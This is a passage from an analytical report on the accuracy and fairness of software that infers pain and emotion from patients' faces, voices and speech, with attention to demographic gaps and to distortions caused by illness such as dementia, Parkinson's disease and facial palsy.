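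The main objection to detecting pain from facial video is that some people in pain hardly show it. Lautenbacher and colleagues excluded 44 of 126 people because their faces did not respond consistently to painful heat. If the same share of patients showed nothing, even perfect facial analysis software would miss about a third of those in pain. The real share could be lower, since some of the 44 may have responded occasionally and clinical pain can be worse than brief heat on the leg.

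Published accuracy figures come from studies that left out many of these people. The American PainChek study excluded anyone who could not fully move their face, and Tarkhan and colleagues excluded patients with facial paralysis or recent Botox. PainChek's checklist partly compensates, because a resident with a still face can score points for groaning or guarding a sore hip. But a resident who lies silent and still could be in severe pain and score almost nothing. Staff who know that someone has a fracture should treat a low score with suspicion.

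### Missed pain and false alarms

According to the FDA's order, a score that is too low can leave pain untreated, and one that is too high can lead to inappropriate treatment. How to balance these risks depends on what staff do after an alert.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients are in severe pain, and a hospital can choose between two cut-offs. The strict one identifies 44% of the patients in severe pain, as in the Iranian study, and wrongly flags 2% of the others. The lenient one identifies 85% and wrongly flags 20%.

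| | Strict cut-off | Lenient cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in severe pain found | 88 | 170 |
| Patients in severe pain missed | 112 | 30 |
| False alarms | 16 | 160 |

The lenient cut-off finds 82 more patients in severe pain but raises 144 more false alarms. It is the better choice if missing one such patient is at least 1.8 times as bad as one false alarm (144 ÷ 82). If an alert only sends a nurse to check on the patient, a missed case is surely far more than 1.8 times as bad, at least until alerts become so frequent that nurses start to ignore them. If an alert led directly to a dose of morphine, a false alarm could cause drowsiness, a fall or dangerously slow breathing, and the lenient cut-off would be much harder to justify.

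The same reasoning applies to emotional distress. If a false alarm prompts a doctor to ask a patient "How are you coping?", the doctor loses a minute and may still learn something useful. But a false entry of "depressed" in the medical record can do lasting harm, so that entry should require a proper assessment, however sensitive the software is.

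## Differences in accuracy by age, sex and race or ethnicity

If a hospital has equal numbers of younger and older patients in severe pain, software that identifies 85% of them may identify 95% of the younger patients and only 75% of the older ones. A hospital that checks only the average won't notice that the software misses severe pain five times as often in older patients.

Software has measurement invariance if people in the same state get the same score whatever group they belong to. For an emotion label, this means:

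chance of the label, given a patient's state and group = chance of the label, given the state alone

Software can meet this condition and still label more people distressed in one group than in another, because one group may really be in distress more often. So comparing how often each group gets a label doesn't establish whether the label is fair. Researchers need a reference standard for each group, and the answer can depend on which standard they choose. For example, software might detect smiles equally well in two groups but infer happiness less accurately in the group that smiles more often out of politeness.

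### Four causes of a gap

| Cause | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal training data | A model has learned from few older faces | More recordings of older people |
| Biased annotators | Annotators overlook distress in one group | New labels, ideally from the people in the recordings |
| Real differences in expression | One group shows less of what it feels | Asking patients how they feel |
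| Different treatment by clinicians | Clinicians ask some patients less about their feelings, so those patients say less | Changing the care |

Large collections of images from the web are demographically unbalanced. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) used two programs to estimate the age, sex and race of 79,902 faces from a public collection that developers use to train image generators. White people made up 50% to 60% of the faces, men made up 57% to more than 70% depending on the program, and adults aged 20 to 39 were heavily overrepresented.

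Emotion labels in the collection are also associated with sex. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no association, the association was 0.42 between men and anger and 0.19 between women and happiness. But the labels came from a model that is only 66.4% accurate on a standard test, so some of the association may reflect a tendency of the model to label men as angry.

Annotators' own expectations can bias their labels. AffectNet, the collection of internet faces that Tsangko and colleagues used to look for shortcuts, has about 450,000 images labelled by just 12 annotators. Tae, Park and Choi point out in *Do Vision Language Models See Emotions Like Humans?* that most of these images were labelled by only one person, so nobody else's judgement can offset a bias. Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, cite a 1976 experiment in which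 people watched identical reactions from an infant. The viewers tended to call the reaction anger if they thought the infant was a boy and fear if they thought it was a girl.

Taati and colleagues warn that health care professionals may underestimate pain in ways that depend on the patient's race. If annotators see a Black patient's pain as milder than it is, or worry as anger, a model trained on their labels will repeat the mistake. None of the software tests described below compares a model's labels with Black patients' own accounts of pain or anger, so the size of this problem in practice is uncertain.

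General AI models can pick up human prejudices without being deliberately trained to. Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026), in *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, showed GPT-4o pairs of computer-generated faces that differed in features people associate with competence or trustworthiness. These associations have little or no basis in reality, but GPT-4o reliably chose the same faces as people. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same competence bias, usually more strongly. The experiments tested judgments of character rather than emotion, but they give no reason to assume that newer models will be fairer.

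### Why a biased reference standard hides the gap

Suppose a hospital has two groups of 500 patients, and 50 people in each group are in distress. Annotators recognise all 50 in group A but only 25 in group B. A model learns to copy the annotators exactly.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in distress | 50 | 50 |
| Patients the annotators label as distressed | 50 | 25 |
| Patients the model flags | 50 | 25 |
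| Accuracy against the annotators | 100% | 100% |
| Share of distressed patients the model finds | 100% | 50% |

The model matches the annotators' labels perfectly in both groups, so a fairness audit that used those labels would show no problem. But the model misses half of the patients in group B who are actually distressed.

A better model would score worse in this audit. If it found all 50 distressed patients in group B, the audit would count 25 of them as false alarms, and the model's measured accuracy for the group would be 95%, compared with 100% for the original model. A hospital using the audit to choose between the two would probably buy the model that misses distressed patients.

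### Differences in expression and in treatment

People from different cultures may express the same emotion differently. According to *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias*, a review of research on facial expressions, people in East Asian cultures often recognise the standard expressions of fear, surprise, anger and disgust less accurately than people in Western cultures. Broad smiles, which Western observers associate with intelligence and competence, may suggest naivety or incompetence to observers in East Asia. A patient who expects that reaction may smile less, even when happy.

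*Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared the facial expressions and self-reports of Korean men and women who watched emotional videos. The differences between the sexes depended on the emotion and on whether the measure was facial expression or self-report. A developer therefore can't correct for sex with a simple rule such as "women show more".

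In the primary care visits that Bedmutha and colleagues used, coders rated clinicians as warmer than average in 53% of three-minute slices with White patients and 34% of those with non-White patients. For engagement, the figures were 81% and 63%. Both differences were statistically significant. The clinicians may have been cooler towards non-White patients, or the coders may have judged the same behaviour differently.

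If the difference in warmth is real, it affects how far a user can trust a flag, even when the software works equally well for everyone. Suppose a model detects warmth with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 in both groups. About 82% of its "warm" flags would be correct for White patients but only 67% for non-White patients, because warmth is less common in the non-White group.

### Western and East Asian faces

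Li, Yeh and Huang (2023), in *The cross-race effect in automatic facial expression recognition violates measurement invariance*, ran the most direct test of invariance in facial software. They compared FaceReader 9 and DeepFace, a free program, on two sets of studio photographs of White Europeans and two of Taiwanese people, all posing expressions. They kept only images on which at least 90% of human raters agreed. For the Taiwanese photographs, they used FaceReader's setting for East Asian faces.

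| Posed emotion | FaceReader, Western | FaceReader, Taiwanese | DeepFace, Western | DeepFace, Taiwanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 100% | 95.5% | 100% | 88.5% |
| Surprise | 100% | 93.2% | 68.2% | 65.2% |
| Anger | 98.2% | 64.7% | 85.7% | 61.8% |
| Sadness | 100% | 58.7% | 79.1% | 47.8% |
| All images | 99.6% | 89.0% | 87.1% | 76.5% |

The bottom row understates the accuracy gap because happy faces, which are the easiest to label, made up 58% of the Taiwanese images but only 41% of the Western ones. When each emotion counts equally, FaceReader's gap grows from about 11 percentage points to about 22. The gap for sadness, the emotion that matters most for a clinic, is 41 points.

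DeepFace mislabelled about 30 of 261 happy Taiwanese faces and none of 98 Western ones. Li and colleagues' conclusion that the programs measure happiness accurately and consistently across races is therefore too strong for DeepFace, though roughly right for FaceReader.

The researchers suspect that both programs had learned mainly from young Western faces. This is plausible, but they didn't have the training data to check it, and the two sets of photographs may differ in other ways. Raters of the Western images had picked one emotion for each face. Raters of the Taiwanese images had scored the strength of every emotion, and the researchers treated the strongest as the rater's choice. The 90% rule may therefore have let through less clear expressions in one set than in the other.

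The study also left out neutral faces because the Taiwanese sets had no suitable ratings for them. It can therefore show how often software misses sadness, but not how often the software labels a patient's neutral expression as sad.

### Older faces

Only the Taiwanese sets included older adults. FaceReader labelled 77.3% of their faces correctly, compared with 91.8% for younger Taiwanese adults. The figures for DeepFace were 61.0% and 79.9%. FaceReader was especially inaccurate on negative emotions, correctly labelling only five of 19 angry or sad older faces, compared with 44 of 61 younger ones.

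DeepFace also failed to process nine images. The published counts imply that six were among the 88 older faces and three among the 377 younger ones. Li and colleagues excluded these images instead of counting them as errors, so DeepFace's accuracy gap between age groups is slightly larger than it appears. Similarly, Taati and colleagues found that their version of FaceReader more often failed to find a face in generated portraits of older people.

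Some of the age gap may come from the photographs. The models in one Taiwanese set were professional performers, who may have posed more clearly. FaceReader scored 93% on that set and 78% on the other, in which 41 of the 61 models were older adults. The study also included no older Western faces, so it can't show whether age causes the same difficulty in every group.

Age doesn't explain the whole difference in accuracy between Western and Taiwanese faces. Even on younger Taiwanese adults, FaceReader was about eight points less accurate than on Western faces.

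Evidence from other tasks is mixed. Lautenbacher and colleagues found that FaceReader was less often correct about pained faces in people aged 40 to 65 than in younger adults. In a study of remote psychiatric interviews, described below, the software did better for people aged 40 or over. That study included no one over 65, so it provides no evidence about people in their eighties, who occupy many hospital beds.

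### Men and women

Sex made almost no difference to accuracy in the tests by Li and colleagues. FaceReader was right about 92% of the time for men and 93% for women, and DeepFace about 80% for both. The NimStim test of general AI models on posed photographs found no significant difference by sex either.

Herbert and colleagues tested six language models on text instead of faces. They took 1,000 written descriptions of people in photographs, with details such as what the person was doing and where, and made a copy of each with the gender swapped. The models then chose from 26 emotions for each description. Because only the gender changed, any systematic difference in the labels between the two versions must come from how the models treated gender.

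Three models, GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek and TinyLLaMA, showed no statistically significant difference for any emotion. The other three showed a significant difference for at least one emotion, including "doubt/confusion" for GPT-4o mini, a label of interest to clinics. Herbert and colleagues conclude that most of the models are biased.

Their evidence for this is weak. Only four of their 155 comparisons were significant, when about eight would be expected by chance if there were no bias. But their test compared total counts and ignored the matching between pairs of descriptions, which made it less likely to detect any difference, whether real or due to chance. A clearer test would count how often a description's label changes when only the gender changes. The descriptions also contained no tone of voice or facial movement, so equal treatment here doesn't guarantee equal treatment on video.

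### Tests that find small racial gaps or none

Several studies of faces, including the NimStim test, give more reassuring results for race. In the "Reading the Mind in the Eyes" test, people see only the eye region of a face and choose which of four words best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. Tae and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Refoua and colleagues in which GPT-4o scored above the 85th percentile of human test-takers on versions of the test with White, Black and Korean faces.

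A percentile compares a model with people who took the same version, so equal percentiles don't necessarily mean equal accuracy. The percentiles do suggest that GPT-4o did no worse than people on any of the three versions.

Akben, Gude and Ajjan (2025), in *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts*, gave GPT-4o the original test and a newer multiracial one.

| Share of correct answers | GPT-4o | People |
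|---|---|---|
| Original test, 36 photographs | 90% | 71% |
| Multiracial test, 37 photographs | 83% | 62% |

GPT-4o scored seven points lower on the multiracial test than on the older one, but people scored nine points lower, so the multiracial test is probably just harder. These averages can't show whether GPT-4o was equally accurate for each racial group in the test.

These tests are good evidence that a recent general model doesn't have to share the weaknesses of FaceReader and DeepFace. But they all use clear, still photographs, so they don't show that such a model is equally accurate across patient groups in an ordinary consultation.

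A study by Tae and colleagues, which appears to exist only as an online draft, suggests that the racial gap in accuracy depends on the model. They tested five vision-language models on 1,440 AI-generated faces, split equally among Black, White and Korean faces. The gap was 3.9 percentage points for the two commercial models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and between 9.4 and 17.1 points for three smaller models that run on a local computer. With 480 faces per race, chance could easily produce a gap of about four points, but almost certainly not one of 17.

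This makes the choice difficult for hospitals, which may prefer a local model because the recordings stay on site. But the accuracy gaps may come partly from the images, since the image generator could have produced a clearer "sad" face for one race than for another.

### Voice and speech recognition

Accuracy may differ more between groups when models analyze sound than when they analyze images or video. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) tested four models that accept all three. Gaps between groups were fairly small for images and video, but accuracy on sound differed widely by age, sex and language. Accuracy was also lower on sound. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash estimated people's age to within five years 63% of the time from their faces but only 36% of the time from their voices.

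Elobaid did not test emotion recognition, so the results are only a warning. They are still relevant to emotion labels because a model that reads transcripts depends on speech recognition. Elobaid cites research in which speech recognition made more errors for speakers of minority dialects and for non-native speakers. If the software transcribes "I'm not coping" as "I'm coping", even an unbiased language model will mislabel the patient's emotion.

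Transcription accuracy also varied between models. Gemini transcribed 84% of words correctly on recordings from one multilingual collection, while Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal transcribed 35% correctly. A clinic can check transcription without emotion labels by having someone correct a sample of transcripts from each patient group and counting the errors.

### White and non-White patients in primary care

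Bedmutha and colleagues provide rare evidence from real medical visits, 74 with White patients and 17 with non-White patients. They averaged balanced accuracy over nine combinations of language model and prompt. The table covers four of the 20 signals, with slice counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Signal | Slices with the signal, White patients | Slices with the signal, non-White patients | Accuracy, White | Accuracy, non-White |
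|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician's empathy | 33 of 416 | 8 of 92 | 0.584 | 0.494 |
| Patient's distress | 18 of 416 | 10 of 92 | 0.584 | 0.515 |
| Patient's sadness | 19 of 416 | 4 of 92 | 0.588 | 0.566 |
| Patient's empathy | 5 of 416 | 1 of 92 | 0.494 | 0.604 |

The models assessed clinicians' empathy somewhat better than chance with White patients, but no better than chance with non-White patients. If this held in general, a hospital using such software could not learn from it how empathetic its doctors are toward non-White patients.

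The sample is far too small to establish that. Coders heard marked empathy in only eight of the non-White patients' slices, so misclassifying one of them lowers sensitivity by one-eighth and balanced accuracy by one-sixteenth (0.0625). For a single model, a gap of 0.09 amounts to one or two slices. Even if all the slices were independent, the margin of error around 0.494 would be about ±0.18. The true margin is probably wider, because several slices can come from the same visit or doctor. Averaging over nine set-ups doesn't help much, since all nine used the same slices.

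Bedmutha and colleagues suggest that the models' higher accuracy on non-White patients' empathy may indicate an unintended bias. But that result depends on a single slice, so it's not worth interpreting.

Researchers would need roughly 100 slices with marked empathy in each group to reduce the margin to about 0.05. At the rate in these recordings, that means about 1,100 slices, or 200 visits, per group. "Non-White" also combines people who may have little in common, and separate results for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients would require about 200 visits for each.

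The researchers also compared the models using the "four-fifths rule", which treats a ratio below 0.8 between two groups as a sign of unequal treatment. LLaMA, the largest model, failed this test on six signals, while the smaller FLAN-T5 and Gemma never did. This doesn't make the smaller models a better choice, because their average accuracy was close to 0.5, and guessing can easily produce similar results for every group.

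### Remote psychiatric interviews

Jiang, Seyedi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and mitigating unfairness in multimodal remote mental health assessments*, studied 73 American adults whom clinicians interviewed over Zoom. Of these, 51 had a current or recent mental health condition. Software judged who had a condition from their faces, voices, words and heart rates estimated from the video. This task differs from labelling a passing emotion, but the inputs are much the same.

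Overall, the software did better for White people than for Black or Asian people, better for men than for women, and better for people aged 40 or over than for younger people. It did worse for younger people even though they were the majority and it had more examples of them to learn from, so having more data on a group doesn't guarantee better results for it.

No single source of information was fairest for every group. Features from the language model LLaMA-65B gave fairly even results by sex, age and education but significantly worse results for non-White people, so a hospital that drops the video and keeps the transcript may not remove racial bias.

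Most of these differences have p-values below 0.001, which overstate how certain the differences are. The researchers trained and tested the software 100 times on different divisions of the same 73 people. Repeating the analysis reduces the noise from how they divided the group but doesn't add any people, so a few unusual participants could produce a gap in nearly every repetition.

The diagnoses could also be biased. Jiang and colleagues note that clinicians in the United States diagnose African Americans with psychotic disorders disproportionately often. Software could match these diagnoses equally well in every group and still be wrong more often about Black patients, as in the example of groups A and B.

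In an earlier study of 3,446 facial images, the same team found no significant difference in emotion recognition between skin tones. The gap in the interviews may therefore have come from another part of the system, such as speech recognition, or from how the system combined its measurements.

### People who belong to several groups

Separate checks by sex and by race can miss a problem that affects a particular group, such as Asian women. Elobaid gives an example from a task in which models judged whether two photographs showed the same person, and the table shows Gemini's accuracy on that task.

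| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 80.1% | 91.1% |
| Black | 94.5% | 87.5% |
| Indian | 87.9% | 93.0% |
| White | 91.5% | 94.5% |
| Average | 88.5% | 91.5% |

The gap in accuracy between men and women averages three points, but it is 11 points among Asian people and is reversed among Black people. With 120 tests per group, some of these differences could be due to chance, but all four models were least accurate on a group of women: Asian women for Gemini and Qwen, and Indian women for Gemma and Phi.

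Equal overall accuracy may also conceal differences for particular emotions. FaceReader was equally accurate for men and women overall, but in the Taiwanese photographs it recognised sadness in 22 of 33 images of women and only 5 of 13 images of men. These numbers are too small to prove a difference, but if the difference is real, a clinic could miss men whose sadness it would want to detect.

Researchers can design image sets to test such combinations. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025) generated 540 images that combine race, gender and age group to study how vision-language models interpret emotions. Real consultations are much harder to balance. If the Observer project reaches its target of 200 visits, dividing them by two sexes, three age bands and four racial groups would leave an average of about eight visits in each of the 24 combinations, and probably none in some.

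A project of that size may reveal large failures, such as software that can't find the face of any patient over 80, but it is too small to show that accuracy is equal across all 24 combinations. A finding of "no significant difference" between them would be very weak evidence of equality.

### Whether new data, new labels or new cut-offs help

Rebalancing helps when the training data include too few people from a group, but it doesn't correct the labels of annotators who overlook that group's distress. In the example of groups A and B, if the hospital collected ten times as many recordings of group B and the same annotators labelled them, the model would still learn to miss half of the distressed patients. New labels would help if they came from the patients or from annotators who don't share the bias.

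Adding more annotators is only a partial solution. GPT-4o beat the average person in the eye-region tests, but when Akben and colleagues had groups vote on each answer, groups of people did better than groups of GPT-4o runs. Groups that mixed people and GPT-4o did better still. Voting, like averaging, still can't remove a bias that most of the annotators share.

Herbert and colleagues tested a form of rebalancing on Mistral, one of the models that had shown a gender difference. They trained it on 100 new descriptions, each in a male and a female version with the same emotion labels. Afterwards, none of the 26 emotions showed a significant gender difference. Telling the model to disregard any gender bias had little effect, and including a pair of matching examples in the prompt raised the number of emotions with significant differences from one to five.

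This result is encouraging for an inexpensive method, but the researchers didn't check whether the labels were correct. A model can produce the same results for men and women and still be inaccurate for both. There was also only one significant difference before the method was applied, so there was little bias to remove.

Another experiment used two copies of Mistral, one trained on 200 descriptions of women and the other on 200 descriptions of men. Both copies then labelled the same 1,000 descriptions, from which all mention of gender had been removed. The table shows how often each copy used six of the labels.

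| Label | Trained on women | Trained on men |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering | 79 | 20 |
| Pain | 51 | 17 |
| Fatigue | 71 | 24 |
| Doubt or confusion | 76 | 25 |
| Fear | 23 | 59 |
| Disquiet | 76 | 188 |

Training data can change a model's labels a great deal. Given the same text, the copy trained on women labelled people as suffering four times as often. Some of the difference may come from which 200 photographs the researchers drew, and repeating the experiment with other samples would show how much. Either way, a hospital that adapts a model using recordings from, for example, a breast cancer clinic should expect the model's labels to change for other patients.

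Developers can use generated faces to fill gaps in the data, such as a shortage of older faces. However, *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) found that the kinds of people image generators produce depend on the emotion in the prompt. The pattern appeared in eight Western and Chinese models. A developer who tries to correct an existing bias by requesting "a sad person" without specifying age, sex and race may therefore introduce a new stereotype.

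Jiang and colleagues kept the model unchanged but gave each group its own threshold, chosen to make the share of cases found and the share of false alarms as similar as possible between groups. The groups' error rates became more similar, but the average F1 score fell by 0.06. Moving a threshold only exchanges missed cases for false alarms, or the reverse, so results may get worse for some groups.

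Separate cut-offs also require data on each patient's race, sex or age, and enough people in each group to set the cut-off reliably. Jiang and colleagues had to leave Hispanic participants out of the racial comparison because there were only two. If the diagnoses used to measure errors are biased, equalising error rates between groups will preserve the bias.

None of these methods can recover a feeling that a patient doesn't show. If people in one group tend to hide distress from doctors, the software will be less sensitive to their distress even with balanced data, careful annotators and well-chosen cut-offs. Asking patients directly avoids having to read their faces, but some groups may be more reluctant to admit distress on a questionnaire. Researchers who use self-reports as the standard therefore need to check the questionnaire for measurement invariance, meaning that the same score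 reflects the same level of distress in every group.

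## Illness, medication and masks as sources of error

Most emotion software is trained on internet photographs, film clips and recordings of actors, so few people in its training data are visibly ill. Illness can stiffen the face, slur speech or make a smile one-sided without changing what the person feels. It can also change a person's mood and face together, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

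### Sadness scores in people with cognitive impairment

Jiang, Seyedi and colleagues (2022), in *Automated analysis of facial emotions in subjects with cognitive impairment*, used a model trained on AffectNet, a collection of face images from the internet. The model chose the annotators' label for 63.3% of AffectNet's test images, compared with 14.4% for guessing. A much higher score would mean little, because two annotators agreed on only 60.7% of the images. The model scored 90.1% on front-facing studio photographs.

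The researchers then applied the model to 493 people, 256 of whom had low scores on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short test of memory and thinking. Participants looked at landscapes, art and everyday scenes on a tablet while its camera filmed them. The model gave the impaired group higher scores for sadness and anger, and lower scores for happiness and neutral. The pattern was the same among the 408 people who had no current depression.

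Nobody asked the participants what they felt while viewing the pictures. The impaired group may have been sadder or less able to control their faces, or the model may have misread them. Age could also explain much of the difference, because the impaired group averaged 73 years and the others 68. Age alone distinguished the groups better (AUC 0.669) than the emotion scores did (0.609). A classifier can be equally accurate at every age and still rely on a model that labels older faces as sadder. The impairment classifier's steady accuracy across ages therefore doesn't justify Jiang and colleagues' view that their results are largely independent of age.

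The team also tried bypassing the emotion labels and using the output of the network layer just before them. This raised the AUC to 0.657, so the faces contained information about impairment that the labels left out. New labels might not solve the problem, since the researchers acknowledge that these patients' expressions can differ greatly from their feelings.

### Landmark errors in people with dementia

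Some errors occur before the software classifies emotion, when it locates landmarks on the face. Asgarian, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations and Biases in Facial Landmark Detection*, tested seven landmark detection programs on images of 44 cognitively healthy older adults and 42 care home residents with dementia. They counted an image as a success if the typical error was no more than 5% of the face's diagonal. All seven did worse on people with dementia, with an average success rate of 64%, compared with 80% for the healthy group.

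The researchers retrained four of the programs on images of other people from the same study.

| Program | Healthy, original | Dementia, original | Healthy, retrained | Dementia, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAN-2D | 81.5% | 61.9% | 96.0% | 90.2% |
| AAM | 87.8% | 71.7% | 94.3% | 83.9% |
| CLNF | 71.9% | 63.4% | 87.8% | 75.9% |
| CFSS | 80.1% | 65.8% | 56.5% | 36.9% |

Retraining reduced the gap for two of the four methods, from about 20 percentage points to 6 for FAN-2D and from 16 to 10 for AAM. The gap grew for the other two. Asgarian and colleagues conclude that retraining can't reduce the gap, which is too pessimistic for FAN-2D and AAM. A hospital can't assume that retraining will help, but it is worth trying.

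With the original programs, the gap was smaller around the brows and jaw than around the mouth, eyes and nose, which software depends on to score pain or smiles. An earlier study led by Babak Taati, a co-author, found the same problem in front views, as *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior* describes. Dementia may not be the direct cause, because care home residents may also have missing teeth or hold their heads differently. The programs are now several years old, and newer ones may do better.

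### Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's disease often reduces facial movement, a symptom called hypomimia. It affects up to 92% of patients and may appear years before diagnosis, according to *Digital Technologies for Symptom Monitoring in Parkinson Disease*.

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Facial Expressions Analysis Based Parkinson's Disease Auxiliary Diagnosis*, trained a model on film clips to recognise happiness, surprise, anger and a neutral face. They then filmed 97 people with Parkinson's disease and 76 healthy people as they tried to make these expressions, with good lighting and spoken guidance. The model was right 80.9% of the time for the healthy group and 58.2% for the patients, whose angry and neutral faces it could hardly tell apart. Because both groups were trying to make the same faces, a difference in mood is unlikely to explain the gap.

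Doctors also have trouble reading faces with hypomimia. In *Facial emotion expressivity in patients with Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease* (Cannavacciuolo, Paparella and colleagues, 2023), 15 neurologists judged expressions posed by 72 people, a third of whom had Parkinson's disease and a third Alzheimer's disease. The neurologists recognised 34.4% of expressions when the person had hypomimia and 47.8% when the person did not. Guessing would give about 14%. The same neurologists scored about 87% on standard photographs of actors, so most of the difficulty came from judging people who weren't actors, and hypomimia added to it.

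Emotion recognition software doesn't necessarily label a stiff face "neutral". In *Changes in facial expressions can distinguish Parkinson's disease via Bayesian inference*, Mouse, Gong and colleagues (2025) filmed 18 patients and 18 healthy people reading syllables aloud, then analysed the videos with FaceReader 7. They reported median scores for single syllables.

| FaceReader score | Parkinson's disease | Healthy |
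|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Sad | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Happy | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The patients' sadness score was more than twice as high, although reading syllables is not a sad task and the study excluded people with previous psychiatric problems. Some patients may still have felt low, but depression doesn't fully explain the lack of facial movement. In *Deficits in the Mimicry of Facial Expressions in Parkinson's Disease*, Livingstone, Vezer and colleagues (2016) found weaker facial muscle responses in 27 patients who were not depressed.

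### When one score stands for both disease and mood

Huang, Bi and colleagues also gave their expression scores to a second model, which identified who had Parkinson's disease with 93.1% accuracy. Mouse and colleagues used FaceReader's emotion scores in the same way and reported an AUC of about 0.96. That figure probably overstates how well facial expressions alone identify the disease, because the three most informative variables were age, education and occupation, and the 67,224 measurements came from only 36 people.

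Even so, both studies treat facial expression as a sign of disease. If a high sadness score is evidence of Parkinson's disease, a doctor can't interpret it simply as a measure of sadness without knowing whether the patient has the disease.

A patient's diagnosis can greatly affect how often emotion recognition software is wrong. In an invented example, a clinic has 1,000 patients with Parkinson's disease and 1,000 without, and 200 in each group are sad. The software identifies 70% of the sad patients in both groups, but it wrongly labels as sad 10% of the other patients without the disease and 40% of those with it.

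| | Without Parkinson's disease | With Parkinson's disease |
|---|---|---|
| Correct "sad" labels | 140 | 140 |
| Wrong "sad" labels | 80 | 320 |
| Share of "sad" labels that are right | 64% | 30% |

Software that isn't given the diagnosis outputs the same label in both groups, though the label is less than half as reliable in one of them. Entering the diagnosis would help only if someone had measured the error rates in patients with that illness. It would not help people whose hypomimia appears before they are diagnosed. A doctor could also count the same evidence twice, by taking a stiff face as a sign of Parkinson's disease and the resulting "sad" label as separate evidence of depression.

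### Facial palsy

Facial palsy is weakness or paralysis of the face, usually on one side, from damage to the facial nerve. *Artificial Intelligence in the Management of Facial Palsy* (Elsherbini, Perlmutter and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which FaceReader analysed 15 patients who were asked to smile before and after surgery. The share of the signal labelled "happy" rose from 13% to 42%, compared with 53% in eight healthy people. The surgery had given the patients a transplanted muscle to smile with, so the increase is not evidence that they felt happier.

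Elsherbini and colleagues describe another study in which 39 patients with muscle transplants and nine healthy people watched funny videos. Software scored their faces for joy and negative emotion.

| Nerve supplying the transplanted muscle | Median joy score | Median negative emotion score |
|---|---|---|
| None (healthy people) | 100 | 0 |
| Facial nerve from the other side | 82 | 0 |
| Both nerves | 10 | 24 |
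| Nerve to a chewing muscle | 0 | 48 |

Automated emotion recognition is useful to surgeons who want to know which operation restores a spontaneous smile. It could be badly wrong as a measure of mood, because a patient who enjoys a joke may get a negative label depending on which nerve the surgeon used.

Human annotators might not correct the error. According to *Facial Emotion Recognition in Patients with Post-Paralytic Facial Synkinesis*, people attribute negative emotions to patients with facial palsy even when the patients are smiling.

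Training a model on faces like those it will assess can greatly improve its accuracy. *Towards Facial Gesture Recognition in Photographs of Patients with Facial Palsy* cites a study of 45 patients in which accuracy on six emotions rose from 23.9% to 66.6% after training on images of palsy. Accuracy was 72% for mild palsy and 62% for severe palsy. There is less evidence on the emotions of most concern in a clinic. Müller, Pfister and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Facial Palsy Treatment*, reviewed 35 studies of AI tools and recommended that researchers record at least "neutral" and "happy", the two emotions they regard as validated.

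A stroke can also weaken one side of the face, but it often spares the forehead, so findings from patients with facial nerve damage may not apply to stroke patients.

### Medicines that change the face

Doctors inject botulinum toxin to weaken overactive muscles after facial palsy. Müller, Zeier and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Analysis of Symmetry and Emotions in Facial Palsy Patients*, followed 11 patients for three weeks after the injections. The patients' smiles became more symmetrical and they reported better social well-being, but none of FaceReader's emotion scores changed significantly. A clinic that relied on those scores would have missed the improvement the patients reported. The researchers suggest that weaker muscle activity offset the gain in symmetry, though with only 11 patients, the study could also have missed a real change in the scores.

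Drugs for Parkinson's disease may cause a patient's emotion labels to change during the day. Mouse et al. and Cannavacciuolo et al. both tested patients before their usual morning medicine, so the same people might look different at an afternoon appointment. Cannavacciuolo et al. also excluded patients with dyskinesia, involuntary movements that long-term treatment can cause, because the movements could interfere with judging expressions, but an ordinary clinic has to treat these patients.

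Antipsychotic drugs can cause involuntary movements, and some also cause stiffness like that of Parkinson's disease. If the software's emotion labels for a patient change after a new prescription, the drug may have affected the patient's mood, muscles or both.

### Depression, schizophrenia and autism

In depression, a label such as "sad" may well be right. Patients smile less, look down more and show more sad and neutral expressions, according to *Multimodal observable cues in mood, anxiety, and borderline personality disorders*. But in *Markers of positive affect and brain state synchrony*, people with melancholic depression, a form in which little gives pleasure, showed less movement in six smile-related action units than people with other forms of depression when they watched a stand-up comedian. Software that looks for an absence of smiles might therefore detect people with melancholic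 depression but miss many with other forms.

A still face is weaker evidence of what a person feels if they have schizophrenia. About 30% of patients have blunted affect, which is markedly reduced expression through the face, voice and gestures. *Computerized assessments of emotional expression and emotional reactivity predict negative symptoms* explains that researchers now distinguish blunted affect from symptoms of experience, such as a loss of pleasure. Patients can have either kind of symptom without the other.

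Calibrating software to a patient's resting face may not solve this problem. In the 2025 study *Emotional mimicry and smiling behaviors in schizophrenia*, people with schizophrenia didn't differ from others in three facial movements at baseline but smiled less during conversation.

The software may measure facial movement itself fairly well. *Subtle impairments of facial emotion expressions in individuals at ultra-high risk*, a 2026 study of people at high risk of psychosis, found strong correlations between automated action unit measures and clinicians' ratings of facial expression. It cautions that few studies have validated such software in patients. A good measure of how much a face moves could help a psychiatrist track blunted affect.

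Autism is harder to correct for because its effects on facial movement vary. *Mismatching Expressions* (2026) found that autistic people moved some parts of the face more than non-autistic people and other parts less, depending on the emotion and on whether they were speaking. A developer therefore can't just lower the detection threshold for autistic patients. Alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own emotions, also affected facial movements, and asking autistic patients who have it to name their feelings is an imperfect check.

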